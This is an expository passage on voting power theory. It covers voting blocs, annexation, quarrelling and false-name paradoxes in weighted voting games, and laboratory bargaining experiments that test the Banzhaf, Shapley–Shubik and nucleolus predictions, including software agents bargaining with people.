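The county boards, the Council of the European Union and the UN Security Council have members with unequal votes or rights. Even when all members have equal votes, some can make power unequal by forming a *bloc*, a group whose members always vote together. Felsenthal and Machover warn against confusing a bloc, which acts as a single voter for as long as it exists, with a coalition, which lasts for only one vote.

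*Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gelman 2003) gives the example of a committee of nine people with one vote each, deciding by simple majority. The committee is small enough to work out who gains from a bloc and who loses. Gelman's election data counted against the coin-toss model in the dispute over the square-root rule, but he considers the model a sensible default for a small body when nothing is known about its members' opinions.

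### From nine single votes to three blocs

Without blocs, a voter is decisive when the other eight split four to four. This happens in 70 of the 256 ways they can vote, so each voter's Banzhaf measure is 70/256, or 0.273.

Now suppose that three voters form a bloc. They vote among themselves first, and then all three vote in the committee for whatever their majority chose. A member of the bloc decides the committee's result only if two conditions hold:

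- The other two members of the bloc disagree, which has a probability of 1/2.
- The bloc's three votes decide the result. This happens when two, three or four of the six outsiders vote "yes", which is the case in 15 + 20 + 15 = 50 of 64 ways.

Each bloc member's measure is therefore 1/2 × 50/64 = 0.391. An outsider is still decisive only when the other eight votes split four to four. Since the bloc puts three votes on one side, exactly one of the other five outsiders must vote with it. This happens in 5 of the 32 ways those five can vote, a probability of 0.156. The average for the whole committee is (3 × 0.391 + 6 × 0.156)/9 = 0.234.

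If three of the outsiders respond with a bloc of their own, everyone ends up with the same power. Each bloc is decisive half the time, and each member decides the bloc's vote half the time, so a member's power is 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25. One of the three remaining voters is decisive when the two blocs disagree and the other two single voters also disagree, which also has probability 0.25. If these three then form a third bloc, a member of any bloc is decisive when the other two members disagree and the other two blocs disagree, so everyone stays at 0.25.

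| Blocs | Member of a bloc | Voter outside | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.273 | 0.273 |
| One of three voters | 0.391 | 0.156 | 0.234 |
| Two of three voters | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Three of three voters | 0.250 | – | 0.250 |
| One of five voters | 0.375 | 0 | 0.208 |

Under simple majority, no system of blocs can raise the average power above its starting level. By Penrose's formula, average power is highest when as many voters as possible are on the winning side, which requires the larger side to win every time. Blocs sometimes let the smaller side win. With three blocs, four "yes" votes can beat five "no" votes if two of the four are in one bloc and two in another.

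### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the others do, but all do worse if everyone refuses. Gelman argues that voters face the same problem. Three voters can raise their power from 0.273 to 0.391 by forming a bloc, and the six outsiders can then raise theirs from 0.156 to 0.25 by forming two more. Each move raises the power of the voters who make it, but all nine end up with less than they had at the start. Unusually for a prisoner's dilemma, cooperation is the selfish choice here, because cooperating within a small group harms the committee as a whole.

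The example differs from a strict prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting is each player's better choice whatever the others do. Once two blocs exist, the last three voters each have a power of 0.25 whether or not they form a third. The second bloc had already raised their power from 0.156. A prisoner can also defect alone, whereas a voter needs two partners to form a useful bloc.

If the nine voters dissolved all three blocs at once, everyone's voting power would return to 0.273, but three of them could then gain by forming a bloc again. Gelman therefore conjectures that no arrangement of blocs is stable if voters keep making whatever move immediately raises their power. He suggests that this could cause political instability even when nobody's opinions change.

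In *Further Reflections on the Expediency and Stability of Alliances*, Felsenthal and Machover (2006) disagree. They calculate how much voting power each member of a single bloc would have if the bloc gave its members equal power.

| Size of the bloc | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each member's measure | 0.391 | 0.352 | 0.375 | 0.313 | 0.313 | 0.273 |

A bloc of three or four is risky because the outsiders can form a majority bloc and turn its members into dummies. In a bloc of six or seven, five members would gain by expelling the rest. A bloc of five has neither problem. It controls the committee, so the four outsiders are dummies and cannot retaliate. Three of the five might be tempted to form a secret bloc inside it, which would raise their measure to 0.5, but the other two could then leave and form a new majority with three of the outsiders. Felsenthal and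 Machover conclude that only a bloc of five is stable, and that in general a stable bloc must have just over half of the voters.

They also call the analogy with a prisoner's dilemma incomplete. In a committee of eight, two opposing blocs of four leave every voter with voting power of at most 0.258, compared with 0.273 without blocs. As in the dilemma, neither bloc would dissolve alone, but any voter can change sides and create a bloc of five, whose members have 0.375 each.

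The stability of the bloc of five depends on the assumption that members of a bloc have equal power. The four dummies could offer one of the five members three votes in a new bloc, keeping one vote each for themselves. That member would then decide the new bloc's position, and therefore the committee's result, with probability 14/16 instead of 3/8. Each dummy's probability would rise from 0 to 1/8. The four abandoned members could then make a similar offer to someone else. If voters can bargain over a bloc's internal rule, Gelman's conjecture looks more plausible than a lasting majority of five.

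### The best size for a bloc

A larger bloc is more likely to decide the result, but each of its members is less likely to decide what the bloc does. For a bloc of m voters in a large committee of n, where everyone else votes alone, Gelman approximates a member's power as

√(2/(πm)) × [2Φ(m/√(n − m)) − 1],

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The first factor is the chance that the rest of the bloc is evenly divided, and it falls as m grows. The second is the chance that the bloc's votes decide the result, and it rises towards 1. For large n, the product is greatest when m is about 1.4√n.

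For a committee of 100, the formula gives a best bloc size of about 14. Each member of such a bloc has a Banzhaf measure of about 0.18, compared with 0.08 if nobody forms a bloc. If everybody joins a bloc of similar size, each member's measure falls to about 0.064. For nine voters the formula gives 4.2, but the best size is three.

These gains require members who often disagree. If two members of a trio always vote alike, the third can never change the bloc's position. Gelman estimates that, in a large body, joining a trio raises a voter's power only if the other two disagree more than a third of the time. If each of them votes "yes" with probability 0.9, they disagree only 18% of the time, and the third voter would be more powerful alone. People with similar views may still want a bloc because it helps them win.

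When a proposal needs more than a simple majority, a bloc can increase its members' power without reducing that of outsiders. Suppose five voters need four votes to pass a proposal, so each has a measure of 1/4. If three of them form a bloc that decides by internal majority, their measure rises to 3/8 each and the two outsiders keep 1/4. The bloc makes proposals easier to pass, because the support of two members and one outsider is now enough. A bloc of four could also give its members 3/8 each, but it would make the fifth voter a dummy.

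Under unanimity, the outsiders gain even more than the members. With five voters, each starts with a power of 1/16. If three form a bloc with an internal majority rule, their power rises to 1/8 each, while that of the two outsiders rises to 1/4 each. The outsiders gain more because they keep their individual vetoes, while the members give theirs up.

### Alliance and annexation

Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Annexations and Alliances*, distinguish two ways a bloc can form. In an *alliance*, members join voluntarily and agree on an internal voting rule, as in the examples above. In an *annexation*, one member takes over the votes of others, as when a shareholder buys their shares.

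If one of the nine voters annexes two others, the committee becomes [5; 3, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1]. The annexer decides the result in 50 of 64 cases, a measure of 0.781. This is twice what each member of an alliance of three would have, because the annexer alone decides how to cast the three votes. The two annexed voters become dummies, with no influence. The six outsiders have 0.156 each, the same as if the three had formed an alliance.

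Annexing one other member always gives the annexer exactly the sum of the two members' Banzhaf measures. Annexation therefore never lowers the annexer's measure, and raises it whenever the other member is not a dummy. For an alliance, a member's power is the product of two measures:

member's power within the alliance × power of the bloc in the whole body.

An alliance benefits its members if each member's power within the bloc, multiplied by the bloc's power in the committee, is greater than that member's original power. Two members can never both gain by forming a bloc. The bloc's Banzhaf measure is the sum of theirs, and its internal rule either makes each member decisive half the time or lets one member decide everything. At best, two equally powerful members break even.

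Three members can all gain by forming an alliance that decides its vote by majority if two of them are equally powerful, the third is no stronger, and the third would still have some power if the first two merged. If the first two each have a measure of r, and the third would have s after they merged, each member of the alliance gets r + s/2. In the committee of nine, r is 0.273 and s is 0.234, which again gives 0.391.

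Comparing a bloc's power with the sum of its members' original powers is a misleading way to judge whether the bloc benefits them. The bloc of three has a measure of 0.781, less than its members' earlier total of 0.820, yet each of them gains. Conversely, in the EU Council when it had 15 members, a bloc of Germany, the Netherlands and Luxembourg would have had 0.1975, slightly more than their total of 0.1951, but no internal rule could have divided this influence without making at least one of them weaker.

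The same error came up in a dispute over a possible Mediterranean bloc of Italy, Spain, Portugal and Greece. The political scientists Garrett and Tsebelis asked why these countries would vote together when their combined Banzhaf index would fall from 0.322 to 0.247. Felsenthal and Machover reply that each government should look at its own measure. If Italy and Spain had two votes each within the bloc, Portugal and Greece had one each, and the internal quota were four, all four countries would gain.

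| Country | Measure alone | Measure in the alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 0.113 | 0.178 |
| Spain | 0.093 | 0.178 |
| Portugal | 0.059 | 0.089 |
| Greece | 0.059 | 0.089 |

If each country had one vote and three votes were needed, each of the four would have a power of 0.133. They would all still gain, but the two larger countries would prefer the first rule and the two smaller ones would prefer this one.

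An alliance can give power to a dummy. Luxembourg had no swings in the Council of 1958, but it already had a customs union with Belgium and the Netherlands. If the three had agreed to vote as their majority decided, each would have had a measure of 3/16. Belgium and the Netherlands would have stayed at 3/16, while France, Germany and Italy would have risen from 5/16 to 6/16. Felsenthal and Machover suggest that an informal agreement of this kind may be one reason Luxembourg accepted a vote that seemed useless, but they offer no direct evidence of one.

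There is also little evidence that political parties choose their partners to increase this kind of power. When Felsenthal and Machover examined 77 governing coalitions, they found only seven in which no member lost power by joining.

### Losing by acquiring votes

Annexation cannot reduce a member's Banzhaf measure, but it can reduce their Banzhaf index. Felsenthal and Machover call this the *bloc paradox*. The simplest example they had found had 13 members, but *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2011) gives one with seven: [11; 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1]. Suppose the largest member, A, annexes one of the members with a single vote.

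| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Game | [11; 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1] | [11; 7, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1] |
| A's swings | 33 of 64 | 17 of 32 |
| All members' swings | 69 | 36 |
| A's Banzhaf measure | 0.516 | 0.531 |
| A's Banzhaf index | 0.478 | 0.472 |

After the annexation, A decides the result more often, but its index falls because the measure of each remaining small member doubles, from 1/64 to 1/32. A small member is critical only when A and all the other small members vote "yes" and the second-largest member votes "no". This happens more often with one fewer small member.

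The index can also mislead a member about whose votes to acquire. In [9; 3, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1], the first member's index would be 0.400 after annexing the other member with three votes, but 0.412 after annexing the one with two. The measure gives a more sensible ranking, with 0.500 for annexing the three votes and 0.438 for annexing the two.

These paradoxes are faults when the index is used to judge whether a member has gained influence. Holler and Napel (2004) quote Felsenthal and Machover's verdict that the index "must, at best, be regarded as seriously flawed", and add that the Banzhaf measure satisfies all the principles behind that verdict.

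### Gaining by refusing to vote together

The *quarrelling paradox* occurs when two members appear to gain power by refusing to support the same proposals. In [8; 6, 3, 2], A has three swings and B and C have one each. Suppose B and C quarrel and will never both vote "yes". The original way to model this was to delete every winning coalition that contains both of them, which here is only ABC. A then has two swings, while B and C still have one each, so the indices of B and C rise from 1/5 to 1/4.

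B and C have gained no swings. Their shares are larger only because A has lost one, so this is another fault of using the index to measure influence. The model is also questionable because, as *A critical reappraisal of some voting power paradoxes* (Laruelle and Valenciano, 2005) points out, deleting coalitions may leave something that is no longer a proper voting rule. Here AB would pass a proposal but ABC would not, so an additional "yes" vote would defeat it.

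Laruelle and Valenciano argue that a quarrel changes how people vote but not the voting rule. If B and C always voted on opposite sides, exactly one of them would support each proposal. A needs only one of their votes to pass a proposal, so A would decide every result alone, and B and C would gain nothing from the quarrel.

Changes in behaviour can still produce surprising results that are not due to the index. In one of Laruelle and Valenciano's examples, three voters decide by majority, and usually the first and third vote "yes" while the second votes "no". The first voter has a 3/4 probability of being decisive. If the second voter starts copying the first, most votes become unanimous and that probability falls to 1/4. But the first voter now wins every time, because the two of them are a majority. The calculation changes one person's vote while keeping the others fixed, so it leaves out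 the advantage of having a follower.

Abizadeh and Vetta prove in *A General Framework for a Class of Quarrels* that certain types of quarrel increase the voting power of some of the quarrelling members, whichever proposed measure of power is used. Such quarrels give members a reason to join a coalition to sabotage it from within. The gain in power is a real feature of voting, so it would be wrong to reject a measure for registering it.

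### Splitting into false identities

A member can also do the reverse of annexation and divide their votes among several identities. A party might split in two before an election, or someone might open several accounts in an anonymous online system. Aziz and colleagues study how splitting affects the combined Banzhaf index of these identities. For example, if three members have two votes each and one of them splits into two members with one vote each, the effect depends entirely on the quota.

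| Quota | Index before the split | Combined index after the split |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

At a quota of 6, everyone has a veto and an equal share of power, so a member who splits into two identities gets two shares. At a quota of 5, a proposal can still pass if one of the two identities is absent, so each has only one swing, while the other two members have three each.

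Splitting in two can at most double a member's index, but it can reduce the index by a much larger factor. Suppose a dictator has 200 votes, 99 others have one vote each, and the quota is 150. If the dictator splits into two members with 100 votes each, their combined index falls from 100% to about 20%, because the 99 others, who were dummies, now have swings. Aziz and colleagues prove that the index cannot fall by more than a factor of n, the number of members before the split, but they do not know whether a loss that large is possible.

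The two identities' Banzhaf measures always add up to the original member's measure, which is the rule for annexation in reverse. Someone who controls both identities still has the same votes and the same influence over decisions. The gains are real only if money or other benefits are distributed according to the index, in which case people would be rewarded for inventing members.

Finding a profitable split is hard in general. Aziz and colleagues prove this with a game in which one member has two votes and is critical only if the other members can be divided into two groups of equal weight. If such a division exists, splitting into two members with one vote each raises the combined index; otherwise the member is a dummy and gains nothing by splitting. Anyone who could always tell whether a profitable split exists could also tell whether any given list of numbers can be divided into two groups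 with equal sums. That division problem is a special case of the subset sum problem, which also makes dummies hard to identify.

Under the Banzhaf measure, a member would need to split into at least three identities to gain any power. *False-Name Manipulation in Weighted Voting Games is Hard for Probabilistic Polynomial Time* (2013) proves that determining whether such a split increases the member's power is harder still, unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is wrong. A related problem is to change a member's power by removing other members. *Control by Deleting Players from Weighted Voting Games Is NP^PP-Complete* (2025) places this problem in an even more difficult class, since it requires both searching through the possible removals and calculating the power each would produce.

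These results offer little protection in practice because they concern the worst cases. Aziz and colleagues generated random games with 5 to 24 members, whose weights averaged 200, and tried every way to split one member's votes into two whole numbers. In more than 92.5% of the games, at least one split raised the Banzhaf index. But fewer than 45% of the splits raised it, so a member who split at random would more often lose than gain.

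## Bargaining experiments with and without a veto player

Power indices are meant to show who can affect a decision, but researchers also use them to predict how members will divide money. Under the rule [8; 6, 3, 2], the largest member's predicted share ranged from 60% of the prize to all of it. Economists at the University of Nottingham tested such predictions by paying students to bargain under three voting rules.

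### The three games

The games come from Brams and Affuso's original article on the paradox of new members. In each game, a strong player has three votes and two weak players have two votes each. The players have 120 points to divide, which the experimenters later exchange for cash.

- In the *veto game*, [5; 3, 2, 2], the strong player needs one weak player, and the weak players can pass nothing without the strong one. The winning coalitions are the same as in [8; 6, 3, 2].
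- In the *equal game*, [4; 3, 2, 2], any two players can pass a proposal, so the strong player's third vote makes no difference.
- In the *enlarged game*, [5; 3, 2, 2, 1], a newcomer with one vote joins. The weak players can now pass a proposal with the newcomer's help, so the strong player no longer has a veto.

The table shows how many points each player should receive according to four theories. The last column gives the naive expectation that players receive points in proportion to their votes.

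| Game | Player | Banzhaf index | Shapley–Shubik index | Core or nucleolus | Proportional to votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | Strong | 72 | 80 | 120 | 51 |
| | Each weak | 24 | 20 | 0 | 34 |
| Equal | Strong | 40 | 40 | 40 | 51 |
| | Each weak | 40 | 40 | 40 | 34 |
| Enlarged | Strong | 50 | 50 | 40 | 45 |
| | Each weak | 30 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| | Newcomer | 10 | 10 | 0 | 15 |

### The core and the nucleolus

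The *core* is the set of divisions that no coalition can improve on by acting alone. In a simple game, a winning coalition can take the whole prize and a losing coalition can take nothing. A division is therefore in the core only if the members of every winning coalition together receive the whole prize.

This requirement is so strict that only veto players can receive anything. A member without a veto is left out of at least one winning coalition. If a division gives that member anything, the coalition's members together receive less than the whole prize. They could do better by taking all of it, so the division is not in the core.

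If no player has a veto, the core is empty, because a division in the core would have to give every player nothing, but the prize has to go to someone. If there are veto players, every winning coalition contains all of them, and the core consists of all divisions of the whole prize among them. A single veto player therefore gets everything in the core.

The equal game has an empty core, so any agreement is open to a better offer. If two players agree on 60 points each, the third can offer one of them 70 and keep 50. The player now left out can make a counter-offer, and so on.

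The nucleolus always exists, so it is a natural substitute. A coalition's *deficit* is the amount it could take by acting alone minus what its members receive. The nucleolus is the division that makes the largest deficit as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. It lies in the core whenever the core is not empty.

In the enlarged game, the minimal winning coalitions are the strong player with either weak player, and the two weak players with the newcomer. Let d be the largest deficit and z the newcomer's share. Each of the three coalitions then receives at least 120 − d points. Adding up their totals counts each original player's share twice and the newcomer's once, which makes 240 − z. Therefore

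240 − z ≥ 3 × (120 − d), or d ≥ 40 + z/3.

The smallest possible deficit is 40, which requires z = 0. Each coalition then receives 80 points, so the three original players must have 40 each. The newcomer gets nothing because a point given to them counts toward only one coalition's total, while a point given to any original player counts toward two.

### Bargaining without a fixed order

Montero, Sefton and Zhang (2005) recruited 160 undergraduates for *Enlargement and the Balance of Power*, and each student played one of the games for ten rounds. The students bargained anonymously by computer. Their groups and roles changed from round to round, so nobody could build a reputation.

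Any player could propose a division of the points at any time, replace it with another, and mark other players' proposals as acceptable. The first proposal with enough support to meet the quota took effect. Each proposal listed everyone's points, so players knew what they would get before they agreed, which they would not have known if coalitions had formed first and divided the prize later. A group would have earned nothing if it had failed to agree by a random deadline of between five and ten minutes, but all 480 games ended in agreement.

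| Average points per round | Veto game | Equal game | Enlarged game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong player, all rounds | 80.6 | 46.2 | 59.7 |
| Strong player, last four rounds | 91.1 | 47.2 | 68.9 |
| Each weak player, last four rounds | 14.4 | 36.4 | 25.1 |
| Newcomer, last four rounds | – | – | 0.9 |

Many students began by sharing equally and later learned to leave people out. In the first round, 17 of the 48 groups gave every member the same number of points, but only two did so in the last. The number of groups that formed a minimal winning coalition and gave everyone else nothing rose from 22 to 41.

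In the veto game, the strong player also learned to ask for more, and its average share within a minimal winning coalition rose from 77 points in the first round to 98 in the last. In the enlarged game, its share stayed at about 69. The weak players could instead form a coalition with the newcomer. They did so in only one of the 64 games in the last four rounds, but having this option appears to have limited what the strong player could demand.

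No theory predicted all three games well. In the veto game, the Shapley–Shubik index came closest. Its prediction of 80 points almost exactly matches the average over all rounds but is 11 points too low for the last four rounds. For those four rounds, the Banzhaf index's prediction is 19 points too low and the core's is 29 points too high.

In the equal game, the strong player's 47 points are slightly closer to the proportional prediction of 51 than to the other theories' prediction of 40. This is weak evidence that the extra vote helped. The two weak players, 2 and 3, had the same number of votes, but player 2 earned significantly more than player 3 and about as much as the strong player. Something other than votes, perhaps the order of the players on the screen, must have influenced the choice of partners.

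In the enlarged game, every theory underestimated the strong player's payoff. The two indices came closest, but their prediction of 50 points was still 19 too low. The nucleolus was the least accurate for the strong player but the most accurate for the newcomer, who earned almost nothing.

The indices were better at predicting the direction of change. In the enlarged game, weak players earned more than in the veto game, and the strong player earned more than in the equal game, which is the paradox of new members in practice. The nucleolus predicts the first change but not the second.

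In *A methodological note on a weighted voting experiment*, Guerci, Hanaki and colleagues (2014) varied whether players kept the same role and whether they could support several proposals at once. These procedural changes affected both the course of the negotiations and how often minimal winning coalitions formed.

### Bargaining by proposal and vote

Drouvelis and colleagues tested the same three games with a stricter procedure, taken from David Baron and John Ferejohn's standard model of legislative bargaining. A lottery decides whose proposal the group votes on, as in the earlier model of bargaining over the EU budget. After 20 failed rounds, everyone gets nothing.

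This procedure has a definite end, so one can work out what selfish players should do by starting from the last round and reasoning backwards. The solution assumes that players accept an offer when they are indifferent and treat players with equal votes alike. In the veto game, it begins as follows:

1. In round 20, the proposer can keep all 120 points, because the others get nothing if they refuse. Before the draw, each player therefore expects 40.
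2. In round 19, anyone will accept 40 points, so the proposer gives 40 to one partner and keeps 80. A weak proposer has to choose the strong player, but a strong proposer can choose either weak player. The strong player therefore expects 1/3 × 80 + 2/3 × 40 = 53⅓ points, and each weak player expects 1/3 × 80 + 1/6 × 40 = 33⅓.
3. In round 18, the strong player's consent costs 54 points and a weak player's costs 34, rounded up to whole points. The strong player now expects 1/3 × 86 + 2/3 × 54 = 64⅔.

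The strong player's price rises with each earlier round, reaching 118 in the first. Neither weak player has a comparable advantage, because the strong player can always turn to the other.

In the equal game, each player expects 40 points before the proposer is drawn. The proposer should then keep 80 and give 40 to one partner. In the first round of the enlarged game, a proposer must offer the strong player 45 points to gain their consent, a weak player 31 and the newcomer 15.

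| Proposer | Keeps | Offers |
|---|---|---|
| Strong player | 89 | 31 to one weak player |
| Weak player | 75 | 45 to the strong player |
| Newcomer | 58 | 31 to each weak player |

A weak proposer chooses the strong player, who requires 45 points, because the other weak player and the newcomer would together require 46. Each of the four players has an equal chance of proposing, so the strong player expects 1/4 × 89 + 1/2 × 45 = 44.75 points. This is more than the strong player expects in the equal game, where a weak proposer chooses the strong player only half the time.

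The next table compares these predictions with what another 160 students earned in the last four of ten bargaining games.

| Player | | Veto game | Equal game | Enlarged game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Predicted | 118 | 40 | 44.75 |
| | Observed | 78.7 | 40.8 | 51.0 |
| Each weak | Predicted | 1 | 40 | 30.4 |
| | Observed | 20.6 | 39.6 | 30.6 |
| Newcomer | Predicted | – | – | 14.5 |
| | Observed | – | – | 7.7 |

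The power indices did at least as well as a theory designed for this exact procedure. In the enlarged game, both indices predict 50 points for the strong player, one point less than the player earned. In the veto game, the Shapley–Shubik prediction of 80 points is almost exactly right for the last four of the ten games, but over all ten the strong player earned 69.5 points, which is closer to the Banzhaf prediction of 72. Which index predicts better therefore depends on how much experience the players have.

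The close match in the equal game is weak evidence for the theory, because average earnings would be about 40 points however much proposers kept. All players had effectively equal votes and the same chance of proposing. The theory predicts that proposers keep 80 points, but minimal winning coalitions usually divided the prize much more evenly.

The results of the two Nottingham experiments also differ from each other. In the last four rounds, the strong player in the veto game earned 91 points when players could propose freely and 79 under the fixed procedure. In the enlarged game, the figures were 69 and 51. An index calculated from the votes and the quota alone gives the same prediction for both procedures, so it cannot be accurate for both.

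Both experiments measure power by average earnings, which suits prize power but can misrepresent influence. Görlach and Motz (2024), in *A General Measure of Bargaining Power for Non-cooperative Games*, illustrate this with two players and a cake. The first player has a 90% chance of receiving the whole cake. Otherwise the second player proposes a division, and both get nothing if the first refuses. The second player proposes to keep everything, and the first, who has nothing to gain by refusing, accepts. The first player gets 90% of the cake on average, but the result would be the same whatever that player wanted.

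Görlach and Motz therefore measure power by how much the outcome would change if a player had different preferences, which gives the first player a power of zero. In voting games, their approach can reproduce either the Banzhaf or the Shapley–Shubik formula, depending on the assumed distribution of preferences.

### Vetoes, delay and unequal offers

Under the fixed procedure, the least accurate prediction was that a veto player would get 118 points. Weak players were predicted to accept as little as 2 points, but in the last four games they accepted only 8 of 19 offers of 40 points. The strong player rejected all five offers of that size.

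Refusing a proposal is riskier for a weak player, because the next one may leave them out. The strong player has to be part of any agreement, so they can wait without that risk. Drouvelis and colleagues found that agreements took an average of 2.4 rounds in the veto game and 1.4 in the equal game. The veto game was the only one in which bargaining took longer as players gained experience.

In *Veto power in committees*, Kagel, Sung and Winter (2010) found that committees with a veto player took longer to decide and reached less consensus than those without one. The veto made being the proposer considerably more valuable. Players without a veto were much more willing to compromise than veto players.

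In the experiments described by Sung (2007) in *Dissertation abstract*, the prize shrank by 50% after each failed proposal in "urgent" committees and by 5% in the others. In the 5% committees, the veto player should have received 92% of the prize as proposer and 80% as a partner. Within minimal winning coalitions, the actual shares were only 62% and 52%.

A sense of fairness may explain why weak players refused small offers, but the same students readily agreed to divisions that left a third person with nothing. They may have disliked earning less than their partner but not minded earning more than someone else. This dislike does not explain the results of the equal game, however, because, as Drouvelis and colleagues point out, it should make divisions there more unequal than selfishness would.

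The theoretical case for a strong veto comes from *Voting And Vetoing* (Winter, 1994), which shows that players without a veto earn nothing in equilibrium. Winter considers deadlines and additional members without a veto as ways to reduce this imbalance. In the Nottingham calculation, shortening the deadline from 20 rounds to one lowers the strong player's expected payoff from 118 points to 40.

A veto may be even more valuable when an agreement stays in force until the members replace it. In the model from *Dynamic Legislative Bargaining with Veto Power*, the veto player eventually receives almost everything, regardless of the original division. Greater patience among the members only slows this down.

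### When payoffs are proportional to votes

Snyder, Ting and Ansolabehere (2001), in *Legislative Bargaining under Weighted Voting*, challenge any use of power indices for bargaining. They object that the indices treat expensive and cheap coalitions alike, although a proposer who wants to keep as much of the prize as possible would not. If a member with two votes asks for a larger share than two members with one vote each would together, the proposer will choose the pair. Competition should therefore equalise the price per vote and make members' payoffs proportional to their votes.

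The difference can be large. In [4; 3, 1, 1, 1, 1], the member with three votes can pass a proposal with any one partner, and the other four can pass one by voting together.

| Predicted share | Member with three votes | Each member with one vote |
|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf index | 63.6% | 9.1% |
| Shapley–Shubik index | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Competition for partners | 42.9% | 14.3% |

The result depends on several conditions, including which weights are used, since different weights can describe the same game. In the equal game, votes of 3, 2 and 2 have the same effect as one vote each, and competition leads to equal shares. Snyder and colleagues therefore use the smallest whole numbers that produce the same winning coalitions.

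Proportional payoffs also require members to be replaceable, which rules out veto players. If everyone has the same chance of proposing, the total number of votes must not exceed the quota plus n − 1, where n is the number of members and the smallest weight is 1. Otherwise, members with few votes earn more than their proportional share because they sometimes get to propose. Making each member's chance of proposing proportional to their votes can restore proportional payoffs.

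Finally, the proof applies to a body with infinitely many members. Snyder and colleagues found the same pattern in games with four to six members but did not prove it for small bodies in general. Montero, in *Proportional payoffs in legislative bargaining with weighted voting*, later found the exact condition under which the pattern holds when the chance of proposing is proportional to votes. The condition is that some assignment of probabilities to the winning coalitions with the smallest total weight makes every member equally likely to be in the coalition that forms.

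The game [3; 2, 1, 1, 1] meets this condition. If the large member forms a coalition with each small member one fifth of the time, and the three small members form one together two fifths of the time, every member is in a coalition three fifths of the time.

The enlarged game from Nottingham does not produce proportional shares. The newcomer belongs only to the coalition with both weak players. If the weak players were included no more often than the newcomer, they would never join the strong player, who would then never be included. Proposers compete for the weak players, which raises their share. Montero calculates shares of 5/14 for the strong player, 4/14 for each weak player and 1/14 for the newcomer. Out of 120 points, this is about 43, 34 and 9, compared with the proportional 45, 30 and 15.

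In data on coalition governments in 14 countries between 1946 and 2001, about 69% of legislatures met the condition. The figure was 100% in Australia and Austria but 28% in Italy. Proportional payoffs are therefore common under this model but far from universal.

The Nottingham experiments hardly test the theory. The veto game and the enlarged game do not meet its conditions, and in the equal game it makes the same prediction as the indices. A game such as [4; 3, 1, 1, 1, 1], where competition predicts a much smaller share for the large member than the indices do, would be a better test.

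### Learning which votes matter

The Nottingham students could not choose how many votes they had. *An experimental study on learning about voting powers* (Esposito, Guerci and colleagues, 2010), a preliminary study, tested whether people who can choose learn to prefer power to votes. In it, 116 students in Japan and France played in groups of four. In each round, two members each chose between two options, and their choices together determined how many votes everyone had. All four then bargained freely over 100 points.

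In one version, a proposal needed 10 of 14 votes, and one option always gave the chooser an extra vote. If both choosers took it, the group's votes were 2, 2, 5 and 5. The two members with five votes each had a veto and could pass a proposal together without anyone else, so both choosers were dummies. If both choosers declined the extra vote, the votes were 2, 2, 4 and 6. The member with six votes had a veto but could pass a proposal either with the member who had four or with both choosers.

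At first, most students took the extra vote. The Japanese students learned to decline it over 16 rounds, but the French students showed no such trend. When the experimenters changed the numbers, even students who had learned the better choice often failed to make it again. They seem to have learned which option was better in one game without understanding why.

The bargaining stage produced results similar to those from Nottingham. Two veto players soon learned to take 50 points each and leave the others with nothing. With votes of 2, 2, 4 and 6, the single veto player's average share rose above the 58 points predicted by the Shapley–Shubik index but stayed below the 100 predicted by the core. The Banzhaf index's prediction of 50 was again too low.

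Learning from bargaining is difficult because a player's earnings also depend on what the others do. Guerci, Hanaki and Watanabe (2015), in *Meaningful learning in weighted voting games*, removed this difficulty by replacing the other three members with fictitious ones. Each student repeatedly chose which of two committees to join, and a theory of voting power determined the payoff. In the later version of the study, *Meaningful Learning in Weighted Voting Games*, students learned to choose the better committee even without information about their payoffs, so they must have worked something out from the votes and the quota.

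### Software agents that bargain with people

If people misjudge voting power, a computer that calculates it might bargain better. Mash, Fairstein and colleagues (2020) built software agents to test this in *Human-computer Coalition Formation in Weighted Voting Games*. The agents were early work and relied on a simple statistical model of human behaviour, trained on 343 proposals from games between students.

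Five players, each with between one and nine votes, had 100 points to divide among themselves, and a coalition needed 10 votes. A randomly chosen proposer named the partners and their shares, and every partner had to accept. If any partner refused, a new proposer had a turn, for up to three rounds.

The model estimated how likely a person was to accept an offer from the players' votes, their proposed shares and their scores on a power index. An agent then searched through the possible divisions for the one with the highest expected return:

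the agent's own share × the probability that every partner accepts.

Under the model's assumptions, the best proposal never includes an unnecessary partner. The agent could always drop that person and give their share to another partner, who would then be more likely to accept.

One agent used the Banzhaf measure, another used the Shapley–Shubik index, and a third used an extension of the *Deegan–Packel index*, which considers only minimal winning coalitions. The original index treats these coalitions as equally likely and divides the prize equally within each. In the veto game, it gives the strong player one half and each weak player one quarter. The extended version assumes that the proposer is always included and that partners share in proportion to their votes.

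Mash and colleagues then let the agents play against 107 new participants. As proposers, the Shapley–Shubik and extended Deegan–Packel agents earned significantly more than people did. The Banzhaf agent did no better than people. It asked for more than the extended Deegan–Packel agent did and had the lowest success rate of the three.

People lost points in two main ways. In 23% of their proposals, they included someone they did not need. For example, with votes of 4, 4, 3, 3 and 3, an agent with four votes offered 25 points each to two members with three votes and kept 50. Human proposers who chose the same two partners always added the other member with four votes. In 41% of their proposals, people offered shares that did not match their partners' relative power, and most of these proposals failed.

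The agents still had to allow for people's dislike of small shares, since 35% of people rejected offers of 20 points or less. Mash and colleagues suggest that the Banzhaf agent did worse because it scored most people as either weak or strong, which narrowed the range of its offers.

All the indices predicted about equally well which offers people would accept, scoring between 0.715 and 0.721 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The comparison therefore does not show that the Banzhaf measure is a poor guide to human bargaining. It also rests on few games, since the Banzhaf agent made proposals in only 57 and the Shapley–Shubik agent in only 44. Much of the agents' advantage over people came from leaving out unnecessary partners, which requires a list of winning coalitions but no power index.

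## The Wuhan experiment: a strong member whom the weak avoid
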